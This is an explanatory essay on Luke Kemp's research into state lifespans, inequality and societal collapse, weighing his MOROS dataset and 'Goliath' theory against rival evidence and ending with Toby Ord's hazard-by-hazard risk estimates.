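# Luke Kemp on societal collapse and catastrophic risk

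## What Kemp means by collapse, and how long states have lasted

Luke Kemp is an Australian researcher who studies why states and societies have collapsed and what their history implies about global catastrophe today. Since 2018 he has worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He came to this work from climate diplomacy. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp in the magazine *Noema*, describes how he watched rich countries' delegations stall the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks, then wrote a doctorate on how far progress on climate, biodiversity and nuclear weapons depended on the United States. He reached a wide audience with a 2019 essay for the website BBC Future and set out his full argument in a book, *Goliath's Curse* (2025).

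People who study global catastrophe disagree about how to approach it. Many assess each threat separately, asking how likely a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is, how many people it would kill, and which threat deserves attention first. Kemp wants more study of what makes a society vulnerable to all of them. He complains in the book that work on global risk tends to turn into a checklist, and he looks to history for an alternative, because past societies survived many droughts and invasions before one brought them down. His approach therefore depends heavily on the historical record and on what he counts as a collapse.

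### The 2019 essay

The BBC Future essay "Are We on the Road to Civilisation Collapse?" defined collapse as a rapid and enduring loss of population, identity and socio-economic complexity. Complexity here roughly means the specialised jobs, institutions and trade links that a large society maintains. The essay's best-known feature was a chart of how long ancient civilisations lasted. The average was 336 years, according to the blog note *The Lifespans of Ancient Civilizations*. The chart covered 3000 BCE to 600 CE and included only societies with agriculture, several cities, military dominance in their region and a continuous political structure, according to P2P Foundation's *Duration of Civilizations*. The Kushite kingdom in north-east Africa lasted longest, at 1,150 years, followed by Aksum at 1,100 and the Olmecs of Mesoamerica and Vedic India at about 1,000 each. The Nanda Empire in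 India and the Qin dynasty in China were the shortest-lived.

Kemp then reviewed scholars' explanations for collapse: climatic change, environmental degradation, inequality and oligarchy, growing complexity, external shocks such as war and plague, and bad luck. He thought the history of these factors could help people judge their own risk, and he judged that, in the words of CSER's notice of the essay, "the signs are worsening".

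The chart adds little to that verdict. An average lifespan gives no reason to think an old society is nearer its end than a young one unless the risk of ending changes with age, and the broadest study available in 2019 had found that it did not. Some entries were also hard to date because "Olmec" and "Vedic" are names for cultures, which have no definite start or end dates. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), Kemp called the 2019 data incomplete and switched from civilisations to states because states are easier to define and date.

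### Goliaths, states and their ends

By the time of the book he had dropped the word "civilisation" altogether. The Latin root implies restraint and good political conduct, which sits badly with Roman crucifixions or with the mass sacrifice of young women at Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids that flourished on the Mississippi about 1,000 years ago. Nor have scholars agreed on what a civilisation is. If writing is the test, the Incas fail it, and if long-distance trade is, nearly all hunter-gatherers pass. What the usual examples do share, Kemp argues, is rule through domination. He therefore calls them Goliaths, after the biblical giant. A Goliath is a society built from several dominance hierarchies, meaning rankings that some people enforce on others by violence or the threat of it: ruler over subject, master over slave, rich over poor, man over woman. An empire is usually the political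 core of a Goliath and never the whole of it. (Goliaths arose, in his account, where three conditions that he calls "Goliath fuel" came together.)

Both terms carry a judgement: "civilisation" is flattering, and "Goliath" implies a brute with a hidden weakness. Readers who accept the name "Goliath" are therefore more likely to accept Kemp's thesis that such societies are fragile. But his definition mentions only hierarchy and violence, so evidence could still show either that these societies break easily or that they don't.

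Kemp uses "collapse" more narrowly than most popular writers do. He defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that extract resources from a territory's population and impose rules on it. Every state before the present ones has ended, and the recorded end is a *state termination*. This may be a conquest, or just a coup that installs a new dynasty while the tax collectors carry on as before. Kemp calls it state collapse or state failure when the government itself falls apart. In a *societal collapse*, which is rarer and larger, the government and economy break down together and the population falls, fairly quickly and for a long time. Kemp says most terminations were not societal collapses.

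Cahokia fits the strict definition well. It had 10,000 to 15,000 people at its height, lost half of them within fifty years of the first signs of trouble, and was empty little more than a century later, along with a wide region around it. Rome fits less well. The city shrank from about a million people to 30,000 and the western empire broke up into kingdoms, but Latin survived, Roman customs continued under Germanic rulers, and the eastern half of the empire lasted another millennium. A peasant in Spain might hardly have noticed the change. Rome is a doubtful case under the 2019 definition, which required a loss of identity. By the 2025 definition, which drops identity and focuses on power structures, the western empire clearly collapsed.

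Losing a state can leave people better off. Kemp's example is Somalia, where rebels overthrew the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre in 1991 and no central government replaced him. According to the book, over the next decade deaths of mothers in childbirth fell by 30%, infant mortality by 24% and extreme poverty by almost 20%. On most indicators, Somalis gained ground on their more stable neighbours, though school enrolment and adult literacy got worse. Siad Barre's regime was exceptionally brutal, so the example is a poor guide to what citizens of a better state would lose.

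### How Kemp built the MOROS dataset

MOROS stands for "Mortality of States" and is also the name of the Greek god of doom. It gives formation and end dates for more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties in 3100 BCE up to 2021. Kemp and an assistant, Oscar Rousham, merged four main sources:

- Rein Taagepera's surveys of the size and duration of empires, which are decades old and lean towards Eurasia
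- the Seshat Global History Databank, a large database that archaeologists and historians maintain
- the four-volume *Encyclopedia of Empire* (2016)
- the Correlates of War Project, which covers only states after 1815

They removed duplicates, checked most entries against other literature, and added 22 states, mainly Chinese dynasties and Korean kingdoms. They recorded both the lowest and the highest credible estimates when experts disagreed about a date.

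Kemp decided whether a polity counted as a state by asking whether it had an apparatus formally able to impose rules, whether its authority could function without the ruler's personal charisma, whether it ruled continuously over more than one city, and how far experts agreed about it. He left out 30 polities because their statehood was unclear or their dates were contested or uncertain by decades. These include the Maya, Rapa Nui (Easter Island), the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete, Venice and the Papal States.

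For the end dates in MOROS, Kemp took the ones specialists commonly use rather than applying a measured threshold, such as a given loss of territory or people. He concedes that specialists seldom define what they mean by the end of a state. Some of the dates stand for long processes, and others are a matter of choice. Crusaders seized and partitioned Constantinople in 1204, and the Ottomans took it in 1453. In his commentary *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024), the futurist Andrew Curry uses the city to show why the researchers worked with ranges.

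In the book Kemp reports an average lifespan of 326 years for all states and 155 years for "mega-empires", his term for those covering more than a million square kilometres. Lifespans range from four years for China's Later Han to more than 1,000 for Byzantium, and a few very long ones pull the average up. If the risk of ending were the same every year, half of all states with a mean lifespan of 326 years would be gone by about year 226. The shorter lifespans of mega-empires suggest that size makes states fragile, but they do not establish it, since an empire that one conqueror assembles quickly may be both very large and badly put together.

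### Do states become more fragile with age?

Samuel Arbesman had studied this question in 2011, using Taagepera's data on 42 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. He found that an empire's age did not affect its risk of ending, a property statisticians call memorylessness. An empire that had lasted 200 years was as likely to end in the next year as one that had lasted 20.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), including Kemp, reached a different answer with more cases in *The vulnerability of aging states*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how the chance of death changes with age, to 324 premodern states from MOROS, dating from between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE. The risk of termination rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries of a state's life and then levelled off, which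 let a few states last a very long time. A person's yearly risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years without levelling off, so almost nobody lives far past 100.

An illustrative calculation shows how rising risk affects a state's chance of survival. If a state faces the same risk every year and has a mean life of 326 years, its chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*t*/326), or 54% for 200 years. Once it has lasted 200 years, it has the same 54% chance of lasting 200 more. Suppose instead that the yearly risk starts at 0.1%, climbs evenly to 0.5% over 200 years, and stays there. Over the first 200 years the risk averages 0.3% a year, which adds up to 0.6, so the chance of lasting that long is e^(−0.6), or 55%. Over the next 200 years it adds up to 1.0, so a state that has already lasted 200 years has a chance of e^(−1), or 37%, of lasting 200 more.

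| Illustrative chance of survival | Constant risk | Rising, then level |
|---|---|---|
| A new state reaches year 200 | 54% | 55% |
| A 200-year-old state reaches year 400 | 54% | 37% |
| A new state reaches year 400 | 29% | 20% |

The table also suggests how Arbesman could have missed an ageing effect. Out of 42 such states, about 12 would reach year 400 under constant risk and about 8 under rising risk, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of four. Out of 324 states, the numbers would be about 95 and 65, and chance would very rarely produce a difference of about 30.

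Scheffer and his co-authors ran the same analysis on 291 polities from Seshat and, according to Resilience, got a similar curve. This is only partly reassuring, because Kemp had used Seshat as a source for MOROS, and an error in the shared entries would appear in both.

The team interprets the curve as a loss of resilience, the capacity to recover from shocks, and a little evidence besides the lifespans supports this. Many kinds of complex systems recover more slowly from disturbance as they approach a breaking point. Kemp and his colleagues point to the Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States, who went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 CE. Population fell and violence rose in each crisis, and each recovery was slower than the one before. The crises were on average a little under 200 years apart, close to the period over which the risk to states rises.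 The match is suggestive, but it comes from only four crises in one region.

Newer work supports Arbesman's view that an empire's risk of ending stays constant as it ages. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, analysed 168 empires from a different database and found a mean lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210. With that mean, constant risk would predict a median of about 207. A test found no significant departure from the constant-risk curve (p = 0.71). As Ciliberti notes, this does not prove the curve right, and setting its one parameter from the same data made a good fit more likely. But his sample is four times the size of Arbesman's, so a small sample is a much weaker explanation for the lack of a significant departure.

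The two sides probably disagree partly because they counted states differently. Ciliberti's database treats Rome and Byzantium as one continuous empire, and it includes Elam, which lasted around 2,000 years, and Venice, which lasted just over 1,000. Kemp excluded Elam and Venice. Including such long-lived states lowers the estimated risk at high ages, which makes the risk curve look flatter. Neither set of choices is obviously wrong, but the ageing result would be much firmer if someone showed that it also holds under Ciliberti's choices.

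The two sides also differ about causes. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist and co-author of the PNAS paper, says in *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), a Santa Fe Institute release, that droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers", whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. Ciliberti found that empires lasting less than three centuries typically kept their full size until the end, and inferred that a rare external shock, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis, was more likely to have ended the large ones. He measured size by the number of modern countries an empire covered. An empire can hold all its provinces while its treasury empties and its officials stop obeying orders, so a steady size is weak evidence that nothing was wrong inside.

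### Weak points in the data

The most serious problem, as Kemp himself says, is that MOROS mixes full collapses with coups, dynastic changes and changes of political form. Even Rome's passage from republic to empire can count as an end. Kemp has marked the Chinese dynasties that fell to internal warlords or coups, and he writes that separating real collapses from the mere replacement of an elite would make the dataset far more useful. Until somebody does so, the ageing curve describes how long regimes last. It may hold for collapses too, but they are a minority of the cases and could follow another pattern without changing the overall curve much. Chi Xu, a co-author of the paper, observes in the Santa Fe Institute's release that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of about 300 years for two millennia. Much of that pattern concerns how long ruling families held power.

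MOROS excludes the Maya, Rapa Nui and the Indus cities, which are among the cases most readers think of first when they hear the word "collapse". Kemp has fair reasons, since nobody can give a lifespan to a state whose start and end are uncertain by decades. Cahokia, which opens his book, was by his own description only on its way to becoming a state. The statistics therefore cover a largely different set of societies from the best-known stories, so neither can simply be used in place of the other.

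The data may make young states look safer than they were. A state that fell apart after ten years left few monuments and may not appear in any encyclopedia. Kemp's rule that authority must not depend on the ruler's charisma also excludes regimes that died with their founder. These omissions would create some of the rise in risk that the study found, but they should matter most in the first few decades. It is hard to see how they could account for an increase that continues for two centuries.

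Even if the curve is right, a list of dates cannot explain it. Scheffer and colleagues name environmental degradation, increasing complexity, growing inequality and extractive institutions as potential mechanisms, but test none of them. They describe their result as "inviting a search for mechanisms". Kemp bases his book on inequality, but some other evidence does not favour him. The archaeological study *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* links greater inequality in housing with settlements that lasted longer.

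## Why Kemp thinks unequal societies become fragile

Kemp's explanation for the ageing of states is growing inequality. His argument in *Goliath's Curse* has four main premises:

1. For most of their history, humans lived in egalitarian and fairly peaceful groups that stopped anyone who tried to rule them.
2. Dominance hierarchies arose where people had "Goliath fuel": lootable resources, monopolisable weapons and caged land.
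3. Power of one kind buys power of other kinds, so inequality grows. So does extraction, meaning the labour, wealth and energy that elites take from the people below them and from the environment.
4. Extraction brings smaller gains and larger costs over time, until a shock that the society could once have absorbed brings it down.

The claim about collapse depends mainly on the last two. Extraction could have weakened Rome even if Stone Age people had been violent and unequal. But Kemp also thinks people evolved to resist domination, and uses this to explain why they so often left or attacked the first unequal societies.

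### Did early humans live as equals?

Kemp says in Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025) that roughly the first 300,000 years of human existence left "no enduring signs of inequality". He gave a fuller account that year on the podcast The Great Simplification. Early people lived in nomadic bands that constantly exchanged members and goods, and recent foragers who live similarly have customs for humbling ambitious men. San hunters in southern Africa mock a companion who brings home a large animal by telling him it is too puny to eat. A group may also expel or kill a bully. After one San man had killed three people, his group talked it over with his family, shot him with poisoned arrows and then all stabbed him, so that everyone took part in the killing.

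Equality in such groups therefore depends partly on the threat of violence. That threat also holds together a dominance hierarchy, as Kemp defines it, but in these groups everyone can make it.

Kemp's main evidence for early peace is a 2013 survey by the anthropologists Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli, who analysed almost 3,000 Palaeolithic skeletons from more than 400 sites. They found six possible cases of lethal violence. Four were single skeletons whose injuries may have come from hunting accidents, and one was a triple burial without clear wounds. The sixth was the only mass killing, at Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, where at least 38 of 64 bodies show signs of violent death, according to Wismayer. Adding the four single skeletons gives 42 violent deaths, or about 1.4% of the sample. The psychologist Steven Pinker had put the Palaeolithic figure at 15%. Kemp objects that Pinker's list of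 sites contains duplicates and only one Palaeolithic site.

The survey could miss violent deaths because a spear through the belly may leave no mark on bone, many old skeletons are incomplete, and people who died in a raid may have had nobody left to bury them. But if the buried dead were typical, the true rate could reach 15% only if fewer than one violent death in ten left a visible mark. The survey is therefore good evidence against Pinker's figure, but much weaker evidence that killing was rare. Haas and Piscitelli concluded only that universal prehistoric warfare "lacks empirical support".

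The evidence for equality has exceptions too. At Sunghir in Russia, about 34,000 years ago, people buried two children with thousands of mammoth-ivory beads. Kemp accepts that a shaman might have won special respect but says such people could not pass on their status. The Sunghir children were too young to have earned much status, so they may have inherited it. Burials this rich are very rare, though, and one grave cannot show that a hierarchy lasted.

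In *Remember David*, a mostly friendly review of the book, Smaje (2026) accuses Kemp of sliding towards a story of regress, in which foragers enjoyed almost perfect peace, health and equality until farming ruined everything. Ted Trainer, reviewing the book for the website Resilience in August 2026, accepts Kemp's picture of foragers but finds his views on how states emerged more debatable. Trainer's main complaint is that the book does not identify a way forward.

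### What Goliath fuel explains

Kemp thinks farming led to rulers only where it produced a *lootable* surplus, one that was easy to see, steal and store. The usual explanation is that somebody had to manage the surplus. Rulers did not appear as soon as farming did, and Kemp estimates that the first states came about 3,000 years after intensive farming.

Kemp contrasts Egypt with New Guinea, where farming began at about the same time. Egyptians grew wheat, which stands in plain view, ripens in a known season and keeps for years, perhaps decades. New Guineans grew bananas, yams and taro. Bananas soon rot, and most tubers keep for six months at best. Farmers can also leave many tubers in the ground until they need them, which makes them hard to tax. Egypt became a state with pharaohs and pyramids. New Guinea never formed a state, even after the sweet potato arrived in the 17th century, when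 its population boomed and its elites traded more luxury goods.

Smaje doubts that crops matter in this way. He argues that states have taxed land and people for millennia without needing to see a harvest, and that potatoes did not help the Irish escape the state in the 19th century. He thinks cereals led to states because they fed dense populations. His tax argument works better for established states than for the first ones, because a land tax or a head tax requires registers and officials. New Guinea's boom is also some evidence that density is not the whole explanation.

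Broader evidence favours Kemp here. In *The Origin of the State* (2022), the economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali compared the two explanations using several datasets that span millennia. They found that growing cereals made hierarchy more likely, and found no similar effect for more productive land. Ortman, Bogaard, Munson and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result for housing inequality in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*.

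*Monopolisable weapons* are those that a small group can keep to itself. Kemp's main example is bronze, which needed scarce materials and skilled smiths, and he says the first Near Eastern states appeared only after bronze axes and swords did. But Monte Albán in Mexico, which he lists among the world's first states, arose centuries before anyone in the region worked metal. Kemp also counts the ocean-going canoes of the Chumash in California, who used them for raids and then developed a hierarchy with slaves. If canoes count as well as swords, one can easily find a monopolisable weapon wherever a hierarchy appeared.

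*Caged land* is land that people cannot easily leave, so their rulers have less need to bargain with them. Farmers on the Nile had desert on both sides, and population growth everywhere left less free land to move to.

New Guinea's farmers had no bronze either, so we cannot tell from the contrast with Egypt which kind of fuel made the difference. Fuel also does not always produce a Goliath. The Indus Valley had grain, bronze and cities of up to 40,000 people, yet Kemp sees no sign of a dominance hierarchy there. He suggests that some farming societies had customs that stopped anyone from gathering too much wealth. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test unless archaeologists can find evidence of those customs other than the equality they are supposed to explain.

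### How power buys more power

Kemp adapts the sociologist Michael Mann's division of social power by source. In Kemp's version, the sources are control of wealth, decisions, violence and information, and the size and skills of the population amplify all four. A rich person can hire soldiers, pay off people's debts in return for loyalty, buy their way into office and influence what the public hears. Kemp adds that hierarchies attract people who crave status or lack empathy, and that holding power tends to make people less empathetic.

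He also cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that capital tends to gain value faster than wages rise. If the wealth of the rich grows just one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, the ratio between them doubles about every 70 years and is more than seven times as large after 200 years.

Real societies interrupt this process when heirs divide an estate or a ruler seizes one, and the interruptions may be common. *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record*, by Dan Lawrence and colleagues, found almost no relationship between how long people had lived at a site and how unequal its houses were. If inequality normally rose with time, settlements occupied for longer should have been more unequal. However, only 23 sites had measurements from more than one period, so the study could not follow many places as they changed.

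In *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, Feinman and colleagues (2025) raise the related possibility that growth allows greater inequality without causing it. Kemp could accept this, since he thinks some large societies stayed equal, but his third premise would then become a tendency that institutions can stop rather than a rule.

### How extraction makes a society fragile

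Kemp explains the final stage differently for early and late societies. The first cities and states had weak means of control, often lacking writing or a large bureaucracy, and their people were not used to obeying. When inequality rose, people left or rebelled.

Later empires could hold their subjects down, so the damage came more slowly. Kemp calls the process "diminishing returns on extraction", which is also the title of his chapter in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). Rome's early conquests brought in so much wealth that the city abolished taxes for its residents and gave them free grain. Later conquests were further away, needed a larger army and longer supply lines, and brought in less. Meanwhile, the elite wanted more wealth, so the empire worked its mines and fields harder, and the silver mines in Spain began to run out.

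Inequality also weakened such empires from within. As elites took more, ordinary people became poorer and less healthy. The number of rich and ambitious people grew faster than the number of high offices, and those who missed out had the means to raise armies. Corruption spread, because wealthy people can bend rules and corrupt officials become wealthy.

Finally, the people in charge stopped responding to danger, which Kemp blames on oligarchy. A small ruling group often profits from the policies that cause a crisis and can shelter from the early effects. This is an example of elite capture, in which those who already hold wealth and power steer institutions and decisions to serve themselves. Members of the group also tend to be alike, which makes their judgement worse. A drought or invasion then does far more damage than it would have earlier.

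There is a good argument that extraction can instead make a society less fragile. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that large centres lasted longer partly because they could take food and wealth from the countryside, which let them feed themselves first in a bad year. The villages may have suffered as a result, though the study could not check this. Extraction might therefore protect the centre of a society while weakening the rest.

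Smaje also objects to Kemp's psychology, which he calls "a 99% sociology of rational political calculus". He reads Kemp as treating kings as bandits and their subjects as people looking for a way out. This matters for the theory because subjects who believe that a king keeps the world in order may tolerate a lot of inequality before they rebel.

### Çatalhöyük and Teotihuacan

People founded Çatalhöyük, a very large settlement of mud-brick houses in what is now Turkey, around 9,000 years ago. For about 1,000 years its houses were similar in size, men and women ate the same food and did the same work, and nobody built fortifications. In the middle of the seventh millennium BCE, house sizes began to diverge and skeletons showed more joint wear, perhaps from heavier work. The inhabitants were gone within a few centuries.

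Economists have estimated that Çatalhöyük's Gini coefficient doubled in about three centuries. The Gini measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one household has everything. It is the average difference between two households picked at random, divided by twice the mean. For example, five houses of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 square metres have a Gini of 0.28. Kemp writes that the rise at Çatalhöyük was larger than the gap between the Netherlands and Brazil today. The comparison is loose because modern figures come from household incomes and ancient ones from physical remains.

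Çatalhöyük is also a poor example of collapse as Kemp defines it, because people left gradually and the town had no known government that could break down. Its history fits the claim that people walk away from growing inequality, but they left over several centuries and could have had other reasons.

Teotihuacan, near today's Mexico City, is a better case because inequality there both rose and fell. A priestly elite built the Feathered Serpent Pyramid in about 200 CE and practised human sacrifice on a large scale. Then somebody destroyed the temple, possibly in a revolt, and the city spent its wealth on urban renewal. Signs of rulers disappeared and housing became surprisingly equal. Later an oligarchy returned, and the city burned. The temple's destruction and the fire both came after periods of strong hierarchy, as Kemp would expect. But nobody at Teotihuacan left a written account of either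 event, and archaeologists cannot say whether rebels or rival elites started the fire.

### How Kemp's theory differs from its rivals

Three other explanations of collapse overlap with Kemp's. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by adding officials, armies and public works, and that each addition takes more resources and helps less than the one before. Peter Turchin, building on the work of the sociologist Jack Goldstone, emphasises the overproduction of elites, in which too many people compete for too few positions while ordinary people grow poorer. Jared Diamond became famous for explaining collapses through environmental damage, although his framework also covers climate, enemies, trading partners and how a society responds to its problems.

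| Theory | What gets worse before a collapse | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Kemp: returns on extraction | Inequality and the burden of supporting elites | Of two equally complex societies, the one that shares power more widely survives the same shock better |
| Tainter: returns on complexity | The cost of solving problems | Cutting officials and armies makes a society safer even if inequality stays the same |
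| Turchin: elite overproduction | The number of people competing for each elite position | Danger falls once war or purges have thinned out the elite |
| Diamond: environmental damage | Forests, soils and other resources | Collapse is likeliest where people have damaged the land most, however they share power |

All four theories can explain why risk rises with a state's age, so that pattern is not evidence for one over the others. Kemp's theory also includes most of Turchin's, so evidence of elite rivalry supports both.

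Elite rivalry may be enough to break up states even if extraction never increases. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, simulated 3,000 years of states in Africa and Eurasia. In the model, each state's land can support a limited number of people, and 5% of those places are reserved for a warrior elite. The number of warriors keeps growing after a state can no longer expand, and when they fill 85% of their places in any region, the state splits and civil war begins. The simulation reproduces much of the historical record, including how many large states there were and how long they lasted. But Bennett wrote the 85% rule into the model and chose the dates of technological advances to fit history, so the result shows that rivalry could have driven these breakups, but not how often it did.

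### Comparing collapses with survivals

The Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality*, a summary of a talk by Kemp, claims that rising inequality underlies every major societal collapse. Even if that is true, it may reveal little about the cause, because inequality may also have been rising in most societies that survived. Suppose one society in ten collapses in a given century, and inequality had been rising in 90% of those that collapsed and 80% of those that survived. Learning that a society's inequality is rising would then raise its estimated chance of collapse only from 10% to 11%. If inequality had been rising in only 30% of the survivors, the chance would rise to 25%.

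Kemp says he looked broadly at hundreds of cases of collapse and in depth at a couple of dozen. One of his own statistics shows the problem with relying on cases of collapse. By one estimate, Rome's inequality was about three-quarters of the maximum possible, at which one person takes everything the others do not need to survive. A study of 48 past societies found about the same level on average. If Rome was typical, its level of inequality cannot explain why it fell when it did.

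Archaeologists can also choose from several signs of inequality, including large houses, rich graves, monuments, human sacrifice and big communal pots that suggest feasts. None is very reliable alone. People can put fewer goods in graves because their religion changed, and Kemp points out that hunter-gatherers built monuments. Having many signs also makes it more likely that at least one will increase by chance. If each of five independent signs had an even chance of increasing in a given century, at least one would increase 97% of the time. Kemp's timelines would be more convincing if he had chosen one measure in advance and applied it to every case.

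Lawrence and colleagues came closer to a fair test, because they compared long-lived settlements with short-lived ones. The link between greater inequality and longer survival was weak (p = 0.06 after allowing for size and region), and inequality was hardly related to how soon people later left. The authors concluded that inequality and survival did not cause each other, and that both increased with the size and complexity of a society. But among places outside any hierarchy of villages, towns and cities, the more unequal ones lasted less long, which fits Kemp's view that inequality was most dangerous in early societies. The study has limited bearing on states, since a city can outlive several of them, as Rome did.

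Kemp has better support for his claim about oligarchy. He cites the anthropologist Peter Peregrine, who compared how societies fared during a period of cooling in late antiquity. The places that cooled most were not always the ones that changed most, and societies with wider political participation coped better. Lawrence and colleagues cite research linking longer-lived cities in ancient Mesoamerica to more collective government. Both comparisons include societies that did well, which Kemp's own case studies mostly lack. However, they measure political participation, and a society can share political power more evenly than wealth.

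## Ranking hazards or studying the vulnerability of the whole system

Kemp thinks past collapses often left ordinary people better off, but a collapse today would be a disaster for almost everyone. If he is right, part of the danger comes from how societies themselves have changed, and a list of hazards would miss it. Other researchers think such a list is still the best place to start.

### Did ordinary people gain when states fell?

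Written accounts of collapse come mostly from people who had a lot to lose. One of Kemp's favourites, according to Wismayer, is the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, an Egyptian lament about the end of the Old Kingdom. Its author describes civil war and cannibalism but worries at greater length about poor people becoming richer. Kemp therefore looks at skeletons, because height partly reflects how well people ate and how often they fell ill as children. People had been getting taller in the regions that Rome later conquered. This growth stalled under the empire, and by the end of the western empire people were eight centimetres shorter than if the earlier trend had continued. People around the Mediterranean started to grow taller again only after Rome declined.

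The eight-centimetre shortfall is measured against a projection that assumes heights would have kept rising for centuries. The basic pattern has better support. In *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire*, Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk (2019) studied more than 10,000 skeletons from between 500 BCE and 750 CE and combined the lengths of four arm and leg bones into one index. The index fell from the second century BCE and was lowest between 50 and 100 CE, when Rome was near the height of its power. It then recovered, slowly at first and much faster from the fifth century. Most of the gain came when Kemp would expect it, but the recovery began about three centuries before the western empire fell.

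Other measures of living standards moved the opposite way. At the empire's peak, Romans ate more meat and a wider range of fruit and vegetables, and lived in better houses. Family incomes in Roman Egypt rose from about twice the subsistence level to about four times, then declined after an epidemic that began in 165 CE. Jongman and colleagues think disease best explains the contrast. Crowded cities, joined by busy roads and shipping routes, spread infections that stunted children's growth. If so, bones improved later largely because the cities emptied, and lighter extraction may have contributed little.

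Historians dispute both halves of this picture. Walter Scheidel argues in *Roman Wellbeing and the Economic Consequences of the 'Antonine Plague'* (2009) that the evidence of illness and early death rules out a cheerful view of Roman life. The skeletal sample may also be biased, because many Romans of the peak period cremated their dead. If the rich did so more often than the poor, the sample would contain too many poor people. *Heights across the last 2000 years in England* (Galofré-Vilà, Hinde and Guntupalli, 2017) found that heights rose under Roman rule and fell afterwards, the reverse of Kemp's pattern, but it had very few data points for the Roman period.

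In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins made the best-known case that Rome's fall hurt ordinary people. He pointed out that good pottery, tiled roofs and small coins became rare or vanished across much of the west. Quite humble households had used these things, so their loss is hard to dismiss as a complaint of the elite.

Depopulation can also help survivors, whether or not their government falls, because it leaves more land for each of them and makes their labour scarcer. The Black Death killed as much as half of Europe's population and eventually reduced inequality, mostly without toppling governments. The average height of survivors can rise even when an enormous number of people have died.

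Somalia poses a similar problem. Kemp's figures closely match those of the economist Peter Leeson. *Better off stateless* (Leeson, 2007) compared 18 indicators from the last years of Siad Barre's rule with the same indicators from 2000 to 2005. Fourteen improved, two got worse, one stayed the same, and the change in income was unclear. The comparison shows how Somalis were living a decade after the state collapsed, but it leaves out the civil war and drought that followed the collapse and killed about 300,000 people.

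Some of the fourteen improvements are also weak evidence. Three are increases in radios, telephones and televisions, which spread in many countries. A fourth is a fall in the share of babies with low birth weight from 16% to 0.3%, which is far below the rate in rich countries and almost certainly an error. Life expectancy and infant mortality improved more in Ethiopia, which had a government, than in Somalia. Leeson acknowledges that his figures cannot establish what caused the improvement and that foreign aid and money from Somalis abroad may have contributed. He replies that the collapse itself helped Somalis abroad to send money, because Siad Barre's government had outlawed the main channel for doing so. Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh found in *Somalia after state collapse* that the stateless economy improved relative to other African economies, but they advise treating all the data with "extreme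 caution".

Kemp has also given examples of collapse doing harm. In a 2019 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, excerpted in CSER's *Civilisational collapse has a bright past* (2019), he noted that 100,000 people died in the first year and a half after the invasion of Iraq, and that the slave trade returned to Libya after its government fell. The evidence supports a modest version of his claim, that some collapses eventually benefited many survivors, especially where the state had been brutal.

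### Why a modern collapse would be worse

Kemp compares modern society to a ladder without rungs, where the higher people climb, the further they will fall, with nothing to catch them. People who left Cahokia could farm or forage elsewhere, but most people today lack the skills to do either, and Kemp accepts that it would take several Earths for everyone to live by hunting and gathering. Modern harvests also depend on machinery and synthetic fertiliser. Survivors trying to rebuild industry would lack the most accessible coal and oil, which earlier generations had already burned.

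Governments in crisis now have nuclear weapons, and Kemp cites estimates in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023) that a full-scale nuclear war could cause more than five billion casualties. The climate would also make recovery harder, because the Earth is warming about ten times faster than it did before the worst mass extinction on record, 252 million years ago.

The other big change is interdependence. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard et al., 2025), which Kemp co-wrote, borrows the image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Somalia could rely on countries that had not collapsed. Its herders more than doubled their cattle exports to Kenya between 1991 and 2000, its emigrants sent money home, and foreign agencies provided aid.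 A society that collapsed along with the rest of the world would get no such help.

These reasons are stronger than Kemp's evidence about the past, because they do not depend on whether Romans were healthy. They show that a global collapse would be terrible, but not how likely one is. Trade lets countries make up for each other's failed harvests, and modern societies have vaccines and scientific knowledge that no earlier society had.

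### Estimating the danger from each hazard

The hazard-by-hazard approach ranks threats by estimating the probability that each will cause a defined outcome within a set period. The best-known example is the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which estimates the chance of an *existential catastrophe* over the next hundred years. Ord defines this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and any permanent ruin that leaves survivors. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he described whether each of the main risks had risen or fallen but gave no new numbers.

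| Threat | Ord's 2020 estimate | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| All threats, including others not listed | 1 in 6 | No new figure |

Ord told readers not to treat his risk estimates as precise or completely objective. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he says they are meant to show the right order of magnitude.

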